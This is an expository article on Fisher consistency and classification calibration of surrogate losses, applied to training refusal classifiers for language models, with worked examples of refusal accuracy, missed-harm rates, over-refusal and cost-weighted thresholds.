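# Fisher consistency of surrogate losses for non-differentiable safety metrics

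## What does it mean for a training loss to recover the best safety metric?

A loss function is the quantity that a learning algorithm minimises when it fits a model to data. It is Fisher consistent for a target if minimising its expected value over the true distribution of the data also gives the best attainable value of the target. Statisticians care about this because many targets are counts, such as the number of patients a test misdiagnoses, and gradient-based training cannot work on a count directly. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and whether the resulting rule also has the best count is a mathematical question.

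The question arises in the training of language models because the usual measures of their safety are counts too.

### What safety metrics count

Suppose that every prompt is either harmful or benign and a model either refuses it or complies. *Refusal accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the model refuses a harmful request or complies with a benign one. The *missed-harm rate* is the share of harmful requests the model does not refuse. A *needless refusal*, or over-refusal, is a refusal of a benign request. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses classification terms for these quantities, with recall as the refusal rate on harmful requests (one minus the missed-harm rate) and false positives as needless refusals.

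The *harm rate* is the share of a model's generated answers that are harmful. Because it measures answers rather than decisions, it can be low even when missed harms are common. A model may comply with a harmful request and still write nothing dangerous. In the corpus of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of the prompts are labeled malicious, but only 1,535 of the 41,944 prompt-answer pairs (3.7%) are harmful.

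A model's score on one of these metrics may not predict its score on another. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sorted the responses of 21 open-weight models into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The rate of needless refusals and the rate of unsafe output on toxic prompts were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = -0.032). Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts in one benchmark and still produced unsafe output on 11.70% of the toxic ones, while the figures for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. The unsafe-output rates are less certain because they varied substantially with the language model used as judge. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise reports harmless responses to harmful requests separately from over-refusal of benign ones. A claim that a loss "recovers the best safety metric" is therefore incomplete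 without a named metric. The definitions below are for refusal accuracy, the simplest case.

### Why a count has no useful gradient

Let $x$ be a prompt and let $y$ be its label, $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for benign. A score $f(x)$ is a real number that a model computes from the prompt. It could be the output of a safety classifier that sits in front of a chatbot. The refusal rule is: refuse if $f(x)$ is positive, otherwise comply. On a sample of $n$ prompts the number of errors is

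$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{y_i=1,\ f(x_i)\le 0\}+\mathbf{1}\{y_i=-1,\ f(x_i)>0\}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a harmful prompt has a score of -0.40 and the model complies, which counts as one error. If a small change to the model's parameters raises the score to -0.39, the model still complies and the sum still contains one error, so the derivative is zero even though the change was in the right direction. The sum changes only when the score crosses zero, where it jumps by one and has no derivative. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, describe the resulting landscape as "flat almost everywhere", which rules out gradient-based optimisers. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, mention methods that minimise the count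 directly, such as mixed-integer programming, but note that they are computationally demanding and scale badly.

More data does not help, because gradient descent estimates its direction by averaging the gradients of single examples, and each of these is zero. This is true even though the error rate over a very large population of prompts may well vary smoothly with the parameters.

A surrogate loss $L(y, f(x))$, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, replaces the indicator. For the harmful prompt above, the logistic loss falls from 0.913 to 0.907 as the score rises from -0.40 to -0.39, so the optimiser can tell which way to move the score. But the loss also keeps falling as the score rises from 2 to 3, where the decision was already right, so it measures something other than errors. An optimiser could in principle reduce the loss on easy prompts, or on the more frequent label of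 an ambiguous prompt, in a way that makes decisions elsewhere worse.

### The probability that a prompt is harmful

Whether a training loss can recover the best safety metric depends on prompts whose label is uncertain. Let $\eta(x)$ (eta) be the probability that a prompt with text $x$ is harmful. When the text determines the label, $\eta(x)$ is 0 or 1. Often it doesn't, so $\eta(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and even the best rule makes some errors.

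Whether an answer is harmful depends partly on what the user wants, which the prompt may not reveal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a technical question about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The sender could be a display technician or someone who intends harm. OpenAI's o3 model, whose safety training was based on refusals, answered one wording of the question and refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. Among all the people who might send the first wording, a fraction $\eta$ intends harm, and reading the prompt more carefully will not push $\eta$ to 0 or 1.

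The other reason is that annotators disagree about labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous wording in the safety policy and real differences in values. When they had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons, each pair of models conflicted on 10-20% of the samples. Those labels are for answers, so they apply to prompts only by analogy. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Paved with True Intents*. They asked people to label prompts to which an ensemble of classifiers gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), and their labels matched those of the original dataset for 72% of the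 prompts. Since the selection favoured hard cases, the result is evidence that prompts with an intermediate $\eta$ exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

These are two different readings of $\eta$, which describes users if $y$ is the user's actual intent, and annotators and their instructions if $y$ is the label a randomly chosen annotator would give. The mathematics requires only a fixed joint distribution of $x$ and $y$, so it works for either reading, but "best" means best relative to the chosen $y$. Oesterling and colleagues also examined a dataset of 350 conversations with 123 human raters each, and found that some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, when the task was to judge the model's reply. If most raters made that mistake, a model trained with a Fisher-consistent loss would reproduce it.

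Majority voting, the usual way to settle disagreements, moves $\eta$ away from one half but never across it when the number of independent annotators is odd. For example, if each of three independent annotators calls a prompt harmful with probability 0.6, the majority calls it harmful with probability 0.648. If each does so with probability 0.2, the majority does so with probability 0.104.

### The best possible refusal rule

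The *population risk* of a rule is its expected loss over the true distribution of prompts and labels, as opposed to its average loss on a sample. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the population risk $R(f)$ is the error rate, or one minus the refusal accuracy. The *Bayes-optimal rule* is the rule with the lowest $R$ among all possible rules.

The rule that maximizes refusal accuracy is to refuse a prompt $x$ if $\eta(x) > 1/2$, comply if $\eta(x) < 1/2$, and do either if $\eta(x) = 1/2$. Refusing is wrong with probability $1-\eta(x)$ and complying is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$, so this rule minimizes the chance of error on each prompt. The decision on one prompt does not constrain the decision on another, so the rule also minimizes the overall error rate.

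An invented population of 1,000 prompts makes this concrete. It has four types of prompt, and the counts are expected values.

| Prompts | $\eta$ | Harmful (errors if the model complies) | Benign (errors if the model refuses) | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 5 | refuse |
| 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | refuse |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 160 | comply |
| 600 | 0.01 | 6 | 594 | comply |

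The Bayes-optimal rule refuses prompts with $\eta$ of 0.95 or 0.6. It makes 5 + 40 = 45 needless refusals and misses 40 + 6 = 46 harmful prompts. That is 91 errors in total, which gives a refusal accuracy of 90.9%. A model that complied with everything would make 201 errors.

The most accurate rule still lets through 46 of the 201 harmful requests, a missed-harm rate of about 23%. No training method can lower that rate without losing accuracy, because the rule already uses perfect knowledge of $\eta$. Anyone who finds 23% unacceptable is objecting to the metric, which weights a missed harm and a needless refusal equally. Unequal weights would move the threshold away from one half.

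The *excess risk* of a rule is its risk minus the lowest achievable risk. A wrong decision on a prompt $x$ raises the probability of error there by $|2\eta(x)-1|$, which is small when $\eta(x)$ is near one half. For example, complying with the 100 prompts with $\eta(x)=0.6$ would replace 40 needless refusals with 60 missed harms, adding 20 errors, or 0.2 per prompt.

### The definition of Fisher consistency

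Write $R_L(f)$ for the population risk of the surrogate, the expected value of $L(y, f(x))$. Song and colleagues state the definition for any ratio of costs between the two errors. With equal costs it reads as follows. A surrogate loss $L$ is Fisher consistent for refusal accuracy if, for every distribution of $(x, y)$ and every function $f^*$ that minimises $R_L$ over all (measurable) functions,

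$$\operatorname{sign} f^*(x)=\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\eta(x)-\tfrac12\big)\quad\text{for almost every } x \text{ with } \eta(x)\neq\tfrac12 .$$

By convention $\operatorname{sign}(0)=-1$, so a score of exactly zero means the model complies. In the running example, the minimiser must give positive scores to the 200 prompts with $\eta$ of 0.95 or 0.6 and scores of zero or below to the other 800. The size of the scores does not matter.

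The guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including those nobody has measured, so a loss that gave the right decisions for these 1,000 prompts but the wrong ones if 0.6 became 0.55 would not meet the definition. It also has to hold for every minimiser. The constant loss $L = 1$ is smooth, and the best refusal rule minimises it, but so does every other rule, so minimising it does not favour the best one.

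"Over all functions" is the most generous part of the definition. It supposes a model that can give each prompt whatever score it likes, with no limits from architecture or size. In return the problem falls apart into separate problems, one for each prompt: find the score $s$ that minimises

$$\eta(x)\,L(1,s)+(1-\eta(x))\,L(-1,s).$$

Fisher consistency therefore reduces to a condition on the loss at each value of $\eta$, which one can often check with a little calculus.

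A minimiser of the surrogate risk need not exist. If $\eta(x)=1$, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$ approaches zero as $s$ grows but never reaches it. Cheng and Duchi therefore state the property for sequences. Whenever the surrogate risks of $f_1, f_2, \dots$ approach the lowest possible surrogate risk, the error rates must approach the lowest possible error rate. This version is also closer to practice, where training stops near a minimum.

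Fisher consistency is named after the statistician Ronald Fisher (1922), who called a statistic consistent if computing it on the entire population gives exactly the parameter of interest. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) draws an analogy with classification, where the Bayes-optimal rule corresponds to the parameter and minimising the surrogate over the whole population corresponds to computing the statistic.

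### Consistency of estimators and performance on finite data

Statisticians more often call an estimator "consistent" if it converges to the right value as the sample grows, whereas Fisher consistency of a loss involves no sample. For training with a Fisher-consistent loss to be consistent in the more common sense, the minimiser on the sample must approach the minimiser on the population, and the optimiser must find the minimiser on the sample. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin, 2018) notes that exact minimisation is possible only with unlimited data and computation.

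With little data the gap can be wide. Suppose a developer has ten labelled prompts of the type with $\eta = 0.6$, and a model free to score that type separately. The sample is itself a distribution, so a model that minimizes a Fisher-consistent loss on it will follow the majority label in the sample. In about 17% of such samples most of the labels are benign, and the model learns to comply where it should refuse. This error comes from the sample rather than the loss, and its probability falls below 2% with a hundred labels.

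Struminsky and colleagues observe that surrogates without Fisher consistency often work well in practice. They also observe that consistent surrogates can be impractical when the number of possible outputs is very large, because the optimiser would have to bring the surrogate too close to its minimum. This problem matters little when a model only chooses between refusing and complying, but it matters more when the outputs are whole answers, because the number of possible answers is enormous.

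### Two meanings of "calibration"

*Classification calibration* is the condition on a loss, applied prompt by prompt, that implies Fisher consistency in ordinary classification. Struminsky and colleagues use the term to mean infinite-sample consistency, while Song and colleagues reserve it for an inequality that bounds the excess error rate by the excess surrogate risk. The two usages agree for the losses in question, because the inequality has an invertible bounding function exactly when the loss is Fisher consistent.

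A model has *probability calibration* if about 30% of the prompts to which it assigns a harm probability of 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other probability. A model can be calibrated without making optimal decisions, and vice versa. If it assigned 0.201 to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 201 of them are harmful, but at a threshold of one half it would refuse nothing and make 201 errors. A model that assigned 0.99 to the prompts it should refuse and 0.4 to all the others would reach the minimum of 91 errors, even though its probabilities would be badly wrong.

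Some surrogates yield probabilities as well as decisions. *New multicategory boosting algorithms based on multicategory Fisher-consistent losses* (2009) reviews two older results that show the difference. The population minimiser of the exponential loss, $e^{-y f(x)}$, is half the log-odds of $\eta(x)$, so one can compute $\eta(x)$ from it. The population minimiser of the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-y f(x))$, is the Bayes rule, which gives only the decision. It assigns the same score of $+1$ to a prompt with $\eta$ of 0.6 and to one with $\eta$ of 0.95.

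## Which losses lead to the most accurate refusals?

Most surrogate losses for a two-way decision depend on the label and the score only through their product $y f(x)$, the *margin*, which is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong. Write $\varphi$ for the loss as a function of the margin. A harmful prompt with score $s$ costs $\varphi(s)$ and a benign prompt with the same score costs $\varphi(-s)$, so the average loss on a prompt with harm probability $\eta$ is

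$$C_\eta(s)=\eta\,\varphi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-s).$$

This curve is the *conditional surrogate risk*. A loss is Fisher consistent if, for every $\eta$ other than one half, the curve is lowest on the correct side of zero.

### Classification calibration

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) turns this into a condition on two numbers. Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest value that $C_\eta$ can approach with any score, and let $H^-(\eta)$ be the lowest it can approach with a score $s$ that is zero or has the wrong sign ($s\le 0$ if $\eta>1/2$, $s\ge 0$ if $\eta<1/2$). The loss is *classification calibrated* if $H^-(\eta)>H(\eta)$ for every $\eta\neq 1/2$, so a wrong decision always keeps $C_\eta$ above the lowest value it can approach.

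A score of zero counts as wrong on both sides of $\eta=1/2$, even though a model with that score complies, which is the right decision when $\eta<1/2$. This is because the curve for $1-\eta$ is the mirror image of the curve for $\eta$, so if zero were the best score at $\eta=0.4$, it would also be the best score at $\eta=0.6$, where complying is wrong.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to the sequence version of Fisher consistency. If a loss is not calibrated, there is an $\eta\neq 1/2$ at which wrong scores do as well as any others, and a population consisting of a single prompt with that $\eta$ (or with $1-\eta$) is a counterexample to consistency. An inequality derived below shows that calibration implies consistency.

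The theorem is about classification in general, so applying it to refusals takes a small inference: refusal accuracy is one minus the classification error rate. This inference requires a system that compares a single score with a threshold, such as a separate safety classifier, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that writes out its own refusals, which has no such score.

### Only the slope at zero matters

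A convex loss $\varphi$ is classification calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and $\varphi'(0)<0$.

Suppose first that $\varphi'(0)$ exists and is negative, and take a prompt with $\eta>1/2$. The slope of $C_\eta$ at zero is

$$\eta\,\varphi'(0)-(1-\eta)\,\varphi'(0)=(2\eta-1)\,\varphi'(0)<0,$$

so some small positive score has a lower conditional risk than zero does. The curve $C_\eta$ is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at zero, and to the left of zero this tangent is above $\varphi(0)$. No score of zero or below can therefore beat $\varphi(0)$, while a positive score can, which means that $H^-(\eta)=\varphi(0)>H(\eta)$. The case $\eta<1/2$ is the mirror image.

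Suppose that $\varphi$ is convex and calibrated. Convexity gives it a left slope $l$ and a right slope $r$ at zero, with $l\le r$. As the score rises from zero, $C_\eta$ initially changes at the rate $\eta r-(1-\eta)l$. If $\eta>1/2$, calibration requires some positive score to give a lower $C_\eta$ than zero does. Since $C_\eta$ is convex, this is possible only if its initial rate of change is negative, so $\eta r<(1-\eta)l$ for every $\eta>1/2$. Letting $\eta$ approach $1/2$ gives $r\le l$, so the two slopes are equal and $\varphi$ is differentiable at zero. The inequality then becomes $(2\eta-1)\varphi'(0)<0$, so $\varphi'(0)<0$.

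Away from zero, $\varphi$ can have any shape that convexity allows. The hinge loss $\max(0,1-s)$ is calibrated despite its corner at 1. The squared loss $(1-s)^2$ is also calibrated, even though it increases beyond 1 and so penalises correct decisions with large scores.

A convex loss with a corner at zero, however, is not Fisher consistent. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2s}$ for $s\le 0$ and $e^{-s}$ for $s>0$. It is strictly convex and decreasing, and it is never smaller than the error count it replaces. But its slope jumps from $-2$ to $-1$ at zero, so $C_\eta$ decreases to the right of zero only if $2-3\eta<0$, or $\eta>2/3$. In the running example of 1,000 prompts, the best score for the 100 prompts with $\eta=0.6$ would be zero, so the model would comply with them and make 111 errors instead of 91. A developer could create a similar corner by doubling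 the gradient on every prompt that the model currently gets wrong.

The example also shows that a surrogate can be an upper bound on the number of errors and still lead to the wrong decisions. Conversely, Bartlett and colleagues prove that every calibrated loss becomes an upper bound when multiplied by some constant.

The slope criterion applies only when there are two decisions. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) note in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* that several widely used convex losses are not calibrated when there are three or more classes.

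### The perceptron loss

The perceptron loss, $\max(0,-s)$, looks like a reasonable surrogate. It is zero for a correct decision and grows with the size of the score for a wrong one. It is the hinge loss with the corner moved from 1 to 0, where the left slope is $-1$ and the right slope is 0. Its conditional risk is

$$C_\eta(s)=\begin{cases}(1-\eta)\,s & \text{if } s\ge 0,\\ \eta\,|s| & \text{if } s<0.\end{cases}$$

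For every $\eta$ strictly between 0 and 1, the expected loss has its only minimum at $s=0$. On a prompt with $\eta=0.6$, the expected loss is 0.4 for a score of 1, 0.6 for a score of $-1$, and 0 for a score of 0. Any nonzero score risks a penalty, and being right never brings the loss below zero.

A model that scored all 1,000 prompts zero would thus have the lowest possible surrogate risk. Since zero means "comply", it would miss all 201 harmful requests, whereas it would make 799 needless refusals if zero meant "refuse". The minimiser does not indicate which of these is better.

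*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a consistency test that does not require convexity. A continuous, non-increasing loss $\varphi$ that tends to zero for large margins is consistent if and only if $H(\eta)<\varphi(0)$ for every $\eta\neq 1/2$, where $H(\eta)$ is the lowest possible expected loss when the positive label has probability $\eta$. In other words, a score of zero, which favors neither label, must never be optimal unless the two labels are equally likely. The perceptron loss fails because both sides of the inequality are zero.

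### What the best scores reveal

The logistic, exponential, squared and hinge losses are all convex with a negative slope at zero, so each leads to the most accurate refusals in the limit, though they produce different scores.

For the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the derivative of the conditional risk is

$$\frac{-\eta+(1-\eta)e^{s}}{1+e^{s}},$$

which is zero at $s=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, the log-odds. For the exponential loss, the equation is $\eta e^{-s}=(1-\eta)e^{s}$, which gives half the log-odds. For the squared loss, it is $\eta(1-s)=(1-\eta)(1+s)$, so $s=2\eta-1$. The hinge loss needs no derivative. Between $-1$ and 1 its conditional risk is the straight line $1+(1-2\eta)s$, and beyond that range moving further in the better direction never helps, so the minimum is at $+1$ if $\eta>1/2$ and at $-1$ if $\eta<1/2$.

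| Loss | Best score | $\eta=0.95$ | $\eta=0.6$ | $\eta=0.2$ | $\eta=0.01$ | $\eta$ from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 2.94 | 0.41 | -1.39 | -4.60 | $1/(1+e^{-s})$ |
| Exponential | $\frac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 1.47 | 0.20 | -0.69 | -2.30 | $1/(1+e^{-2s})$ |
| Squared | $2\eta-1$ | 0.90 | 0.20 | -0.60 | -0.98 | $(1+s)/2$ |
| Hinge | $\operatorname{sign}(\eta-\frac12)$ | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | not recoverable |

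All four rows have the same signs, so they have the same 91 errors. The difference in scores matters if the developer later decides that missed harm is worse than needless refusal and wants to refuse the prompts with $\eta=0.2$ too. With the first three losses, lowering the threshold is enough. With the hinge loss, those prompts have the same score as the ones with $\eta=0.01$, so no threshold separates them and the developer has to retrain with different costs.

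### From excess loss to excess errors

Training stops before the surrogate loss reaches its minimum, so a developer also needs a bound on the extra errors that a given excess loss allows. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, traces such bounds to a 2004 paper by Tong Zhang, whose results Bartlett and colleagues extended into a general method.

Let $t=|2\eta-1|$ be the excess error from a wrong decision on a prompt. The smallest surrogate excess at which a model can make that mistake is $H^-(\eta)-H(\eta)$. For a convex calibrated loss, $H^-(\eta)$ is just $\varphi(0)$, and the difference as a function of $t$ is the *psi-transform*:

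$$\psi(t)=\varphi(0)-H\!\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right).$$

For other losses, $\psi$ is the largest convex function that lies nowhere above the difference. If $R^*$ and $R_\varphi^*$ are the lowest achievable error rate and surrogate risk, then every rule $f$ satisfies

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*.$$

To prove the inequality, let $Z$ be $|2\eta(x)-1|$ on prompts where $f$ decides wrongly and zero elsewhere, so that the excess error rate is the average of $Z$. Because $\psi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that $\psi$ of this average is at most the average of $\psi(Z)$. On prompts where $f$ decides correctly, $\psi(Z)=\psi(0)=0$, which cannot exceed the surrogate excess. On the others, $\psi(Z)$ is at most $H^--H$, which is at most the surrogate excess. Averaging over prompts gives the inequality. A calibrated loss has $\psi(t)>0$ for every $t>0$, so the excess error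 must vanish when the surrogate excess does. This proves the remaining half of the equivalence between calibration and Fisher consistency.

No better bound holds for all distributions. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a rule whose excess error is $t$ and whose surrogate excess is as close to $\psi(t)$ as one likes.

For the logistic loss, substituting the log-odds into $C_\eta$ gives the entropy $H(\eta)=-\eta\log\eta-(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$, and therefore

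$$\psi(t)=\tfrac12\big[(1+t)\log(1+t)+(1-t)\log(1-t)\big].$$

This function and its first derivative are both zero at $t=0$. Its second derivative is $1/(1-t^2)$, which is at least 1. Integrating twice gives $\psi(t)\ge t^2/2$, and so

$$R(f)-R^*\le\sqrt{2\,\big(R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*\big)}.$$

A surrogate excess of 0.02 nats (the unit of logistic loss with natural logarithms) allows an excess error of up to $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, or 20 percentage points. The exact $\psi$ gives 19.9, so the simplified bound is nearly as tight. A 20-point gap occurs, for example, when every prompt has $\eta=0.6$ and the model gives each one a score of zero. The model's loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$, close to the minimum of 0.673, but its error rate is 60% when it could be 40%.

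In a mixed population, the same bound can be much larger than the actual extra error. If a model in the running example gives the best logistic score to every prompt except the 100 with $\eta=0.6$, which it scores zero, its surrogate excess is 0.0020 nats. The bound allows 6.3 extra percentage points of error, but the actual increase is 2 points.

The bound also doesn't imply that a model with higher logistic loss makes more errors. Suppose a second model gives the best scores except on the 100 prompts with $\eta=0.95$, where its score is 6 instead of 2.94. Its excess logistic loss is about 0.010 nats, five times the first model's, but it makes no extra errors. A developer who chose the model with the lower logistic loss would therefore pick the first, which has lower refusal accuracy.

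### Does the hinge loss give a better guarantee?

For the hinge loss, $H(\eta)=2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ and $\psi(t)=t$. The excess error is never larger than the surrogate excess, so a surrogate excess of 0.02 allows at most 2 percentage points of excess error. Multiplying a loss by a constant changes these figures, so the shape of the bounds is more informative than a direct comparison of the numbers. To halve the bound on excess error, a developer must halve the hinge excess but cut the logistic excess to a quarter. The exponential loss, with $\psi(t)=1-\sqrt{1-t^2}$, and the squared loss, with $\psi(t)=t^2$, have the same square-root behaviour as the logistic loss.

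*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that the square-root rate near zero is both an upper and a lower bound for smooth margin losses, under mild assumptions, so a better proof technique could not improve it in general. But this rate describes the worst case over distributions, which requires many prompts with $\eta$ close to one half. Frank proves a linear bound for distributions in which $\eta$ stays at least a fixed distance from one half. In the running example, $|2\eta-1|$ is at least 0.2 for every prompt. Since $\psi(t)/t$ increases with $t$, the excess error is at most $0.2/\psi(0.2)\approx 9.9$ times the logistic excess. For the model with a logistic excess of 0.0020 nats, this gives a bound of 2.0 percentage points, which equals the true excess error.

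A developer can also change the distribution by training on aggregated labels, such as majority votes. Cheng and Duchi show that this yields bounds that are linear over part of the range when label noise is low. In the example, a majority vote of three annotators raises $\eta$ from 0.6 to 0.648. This more than doubles the smallest logistic excess at which a model can still comply, from 0.020 to 0.044 nats, although the mistake is no more harmful than before.

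With limited data, the curvature that weakens the logistic bound also helps, because it can make the surrogate risk converge faster. Bartlett and colleagues show that for small convex classes of models, the surrogate risk of a sufficiently curved loss can approach the best in the class at a rate close to $1/n$ in the number of examples $n$, while the rate for flatter losses is closer to $1/\sqrt n$. In their simulations of linear models with ten inputs and up to 10,000 examples, the surrogate excess fell roughly as $1/n$ for two curved losses, as predicted, and more slowly for a flatter one. The logistic bound takes the square root of the surrogate excess, which turns $1/n$ into $1/\sqrt n$, so the hinge and logistic losses can have about the same guarantee when the class contains the best scores. If $\eta$ also stays away from one half, the curved loss has the better guarantee. These rates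 apply at most to something like a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, because the scores of a fully fine-tuned language model do not form a small convex class.

It is even possible to have a smooth convex loss with a linear bound. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, construct one for every discrete target. They take the entropy function that generates an ordinary smooth loss, build the target's own lowest achievable risk into it, and pair the resulting loss with a tailored rule for turning scores into decisions. In the two-way case, rounding off the corner of the hinge loss is enough:

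$$\varphi(s)=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } s\le\frac12,\\ \frac12\big(\frac32-s\big)^2 & \text{if } \frac12<s<\frac32,\\ 0 & \text{if } s\ge\frac32.\end{cases}$$

If $\eta>1/2$, a score of $\frac12$ has a conditional risk of $\frac32-\eta$, which is $\eta-\frac12=t/2$ lower than $\varphi(0)=1$. So $\psi(t)\ge t/2$, and a surrogate excess of 0.02 allows at most 4 percentage points of excess error. The square root therefore comes from curvature at zero, where this loss is straight, and smoothness elsewhere does not weaken the bound. The rounding also lets us recover $\eta$ from the best score, which is $\frac32-\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$ for $\eta>1/2$. This score is 0.83 at $\eta=0.6$ and 1.45 at $\eta=0.95$.

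### Non-convex losses

The sigmoid loss $\varphi(s)=1-\tanh(s)$ is smooth and has the same linear bound as the hinge loss, $\psi(t)=t$. It is also bounded, so a few bad labels influence training less than they would with the logistic loss. If an annotator mislabels a benign prompt as harmful and the model gives it a score of $-20$, the logistic loss is 20 and the sigmoid loss is just under 2.

The sigmoid loss has a conditional risk of $1+(1-2\eta)\tanh(s)$. When $\eta\neq 1/2$, this risk keeps falling as the score $s$ moves in the right direction but never reaches its lower limit. It therefore has no minimiser, and only the sequence version of Fisher consistency is meaningful. The best scores for $\eta=0.6$ and $\eta=0.95$ both tend to infinity, so one can't recover $\eta$ from them.

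The sigmoid loss is also harder to optimise. With a convex $\varphi$ and a score that is linear in the parameters, as for a linear classifier on frozen features, training is a convex problem and standard methods find the global minimum. The sigmoid loss removes that guarantee. Fine-tuning a whole network is non-convex with either loss, but the gradients still differ. On a harmful prompt with a score of $-3$, the slope of the logistic loss is $-0.95$ and that of the sigmoid loss is about $-0.01$, so training with the sigmoid loss does little to correct a confident error. The linear bound limits the number of errors once the surrogate excess is small, but with such small gradients training may never make it small.

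## What if missed harm costs more or has a ceiling?

Refusal accuracy gives a missed harm and a needless refusal the same weight. Suppose instead that a needless refusal costs 1 and a missed harm costs $c$. Refusing a prompt then has an expected cost of $1-\eta$, and complying has an expected cost of $c\,\eta$. Refusing is cheaper when

$$\eta(x)>\alpha,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If a missed harm counts nine times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold is 0.1. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the best rule now also refuses the 200 prompts with $\eta=0.2$. Missed harms fall from 46 to 6 and needless refusals rise from 45 to 205, so the weighted total falls from $9\cdot 46+45=459$ to $9\cdot 6+205=259$.

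The lower-cost rule makes 211 errors, and a model that never refuses makes 201. A developer comparing the two on refusal accuracy would therefore prefer the model that never refuses, despite its total cost of 1,809.

### Which surrogates find the new threshold?

Let $L_1(s)$ be the loss on a harmful prompt with score $s$ and $L_{-1}(s)$ the loss on a benign one. Scott gave a test for such losses in 2012, which Song and colleagues restate. It applies when both losses are convex and have slopes at zero, $a$ for $L_1$ and $b$ for $L_{-1}$. Minimising them is then Fisher consistent for the threshold $\alpha$ exactly when

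$$a<0<b\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha a+(1-\alpha)b=0.$$

As with equal costs, the sign of the best score depends on the slope of the conditional surrogate risk at zero, $\eta a+(1-\eta)b$. This slope must be negative for $\eta>\alpha$ and positive for $\eta<\alpha$. Since it is linear in $\eta$, it must cross zero at $\alpha$, which is what the equation states.

Weighting the two classes by their costs passes the test. Take any convex calibrated margin loss $\varphi$ and set $L_1(s)=(1-\alpha)\varphi(s)$ and $L_{-1}(s)=\alpha\varphi(-s)$. The left side of the equation becomes

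$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\varphi'(0)-(1-\alpha)\alpha\varphi'(0)=0.$$

For the logistic loss, the weights add $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ to every best score. With $\alpha=0.1$ this is $\log 9\approx 2.20$, so the best scores for the four types of prompt become 5.14, 2.60, 0.81 and -2.40. The prompts with $\eta=0.2$ now have a positive score, as they should.

The unweighted logistic loss fails because its slopes at zero are $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$, which makes the left side 0.4. But its best score is the log-odds, so moving the refusal threshold from 0 to $-2.20$ gives the same decisions as weighting. The hinge loss must be weighted during training because $\eta$ cannot be recovered from its best scores.

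Rebalancing the training data also changes the threshold. If a developer resamples the 1,000 prompts so that half are harmful, each harmful prompt counts $799/201\approx 4$ times as much as a benign one, and the threshold moves to the original share of harmful prompts, 0.201. Also weighting the harmful prompts by nine would lower the threshold to about 0.027.

### One trained model for every cost ratio

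A developer who doesn't yet know the costs can train once and choose the threshold later. This is the *plug-in* method: estimate $\eta$, then plug the estimate into the best rule. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2018), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, prove a bound that covers every cost ratio at once. Let $\hat\eta(x)$ be the probability that the model's score implies. If a needless refusal costs $\alpha$ and a missed harm costs $1-\alpha$, then for the logistic loss

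$$\text{excess cost}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(\text{excess logistic loss})}.$$

A wrong decision on a prompt has an excess cost of $|\eta-\alpha|$. The decision is wrong only if $\eta$ and $\hat\eta$ lie on opposite sides of $\alpha$, so the excess cost is at most $|\eta-\hat\eta|$. The excess logistic loss on the prompt is at least $2(\eta-\hat\eta)^2$. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound for one prompt, and Jensen's inequality extends it to the average. The costs affect this argument only by setting the threshold $\alpha$.

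The guarantee is weak when the costs are very unequal. An excess loss of 0.002 nats allows an excess cost of 0.032 per prompt in these units. If a needless refusal costs 1 and a missed harm costs 9, the allowed excess is ten times as large, or 316 over 1,000 prompts. This is more than the total cost of the best rule.

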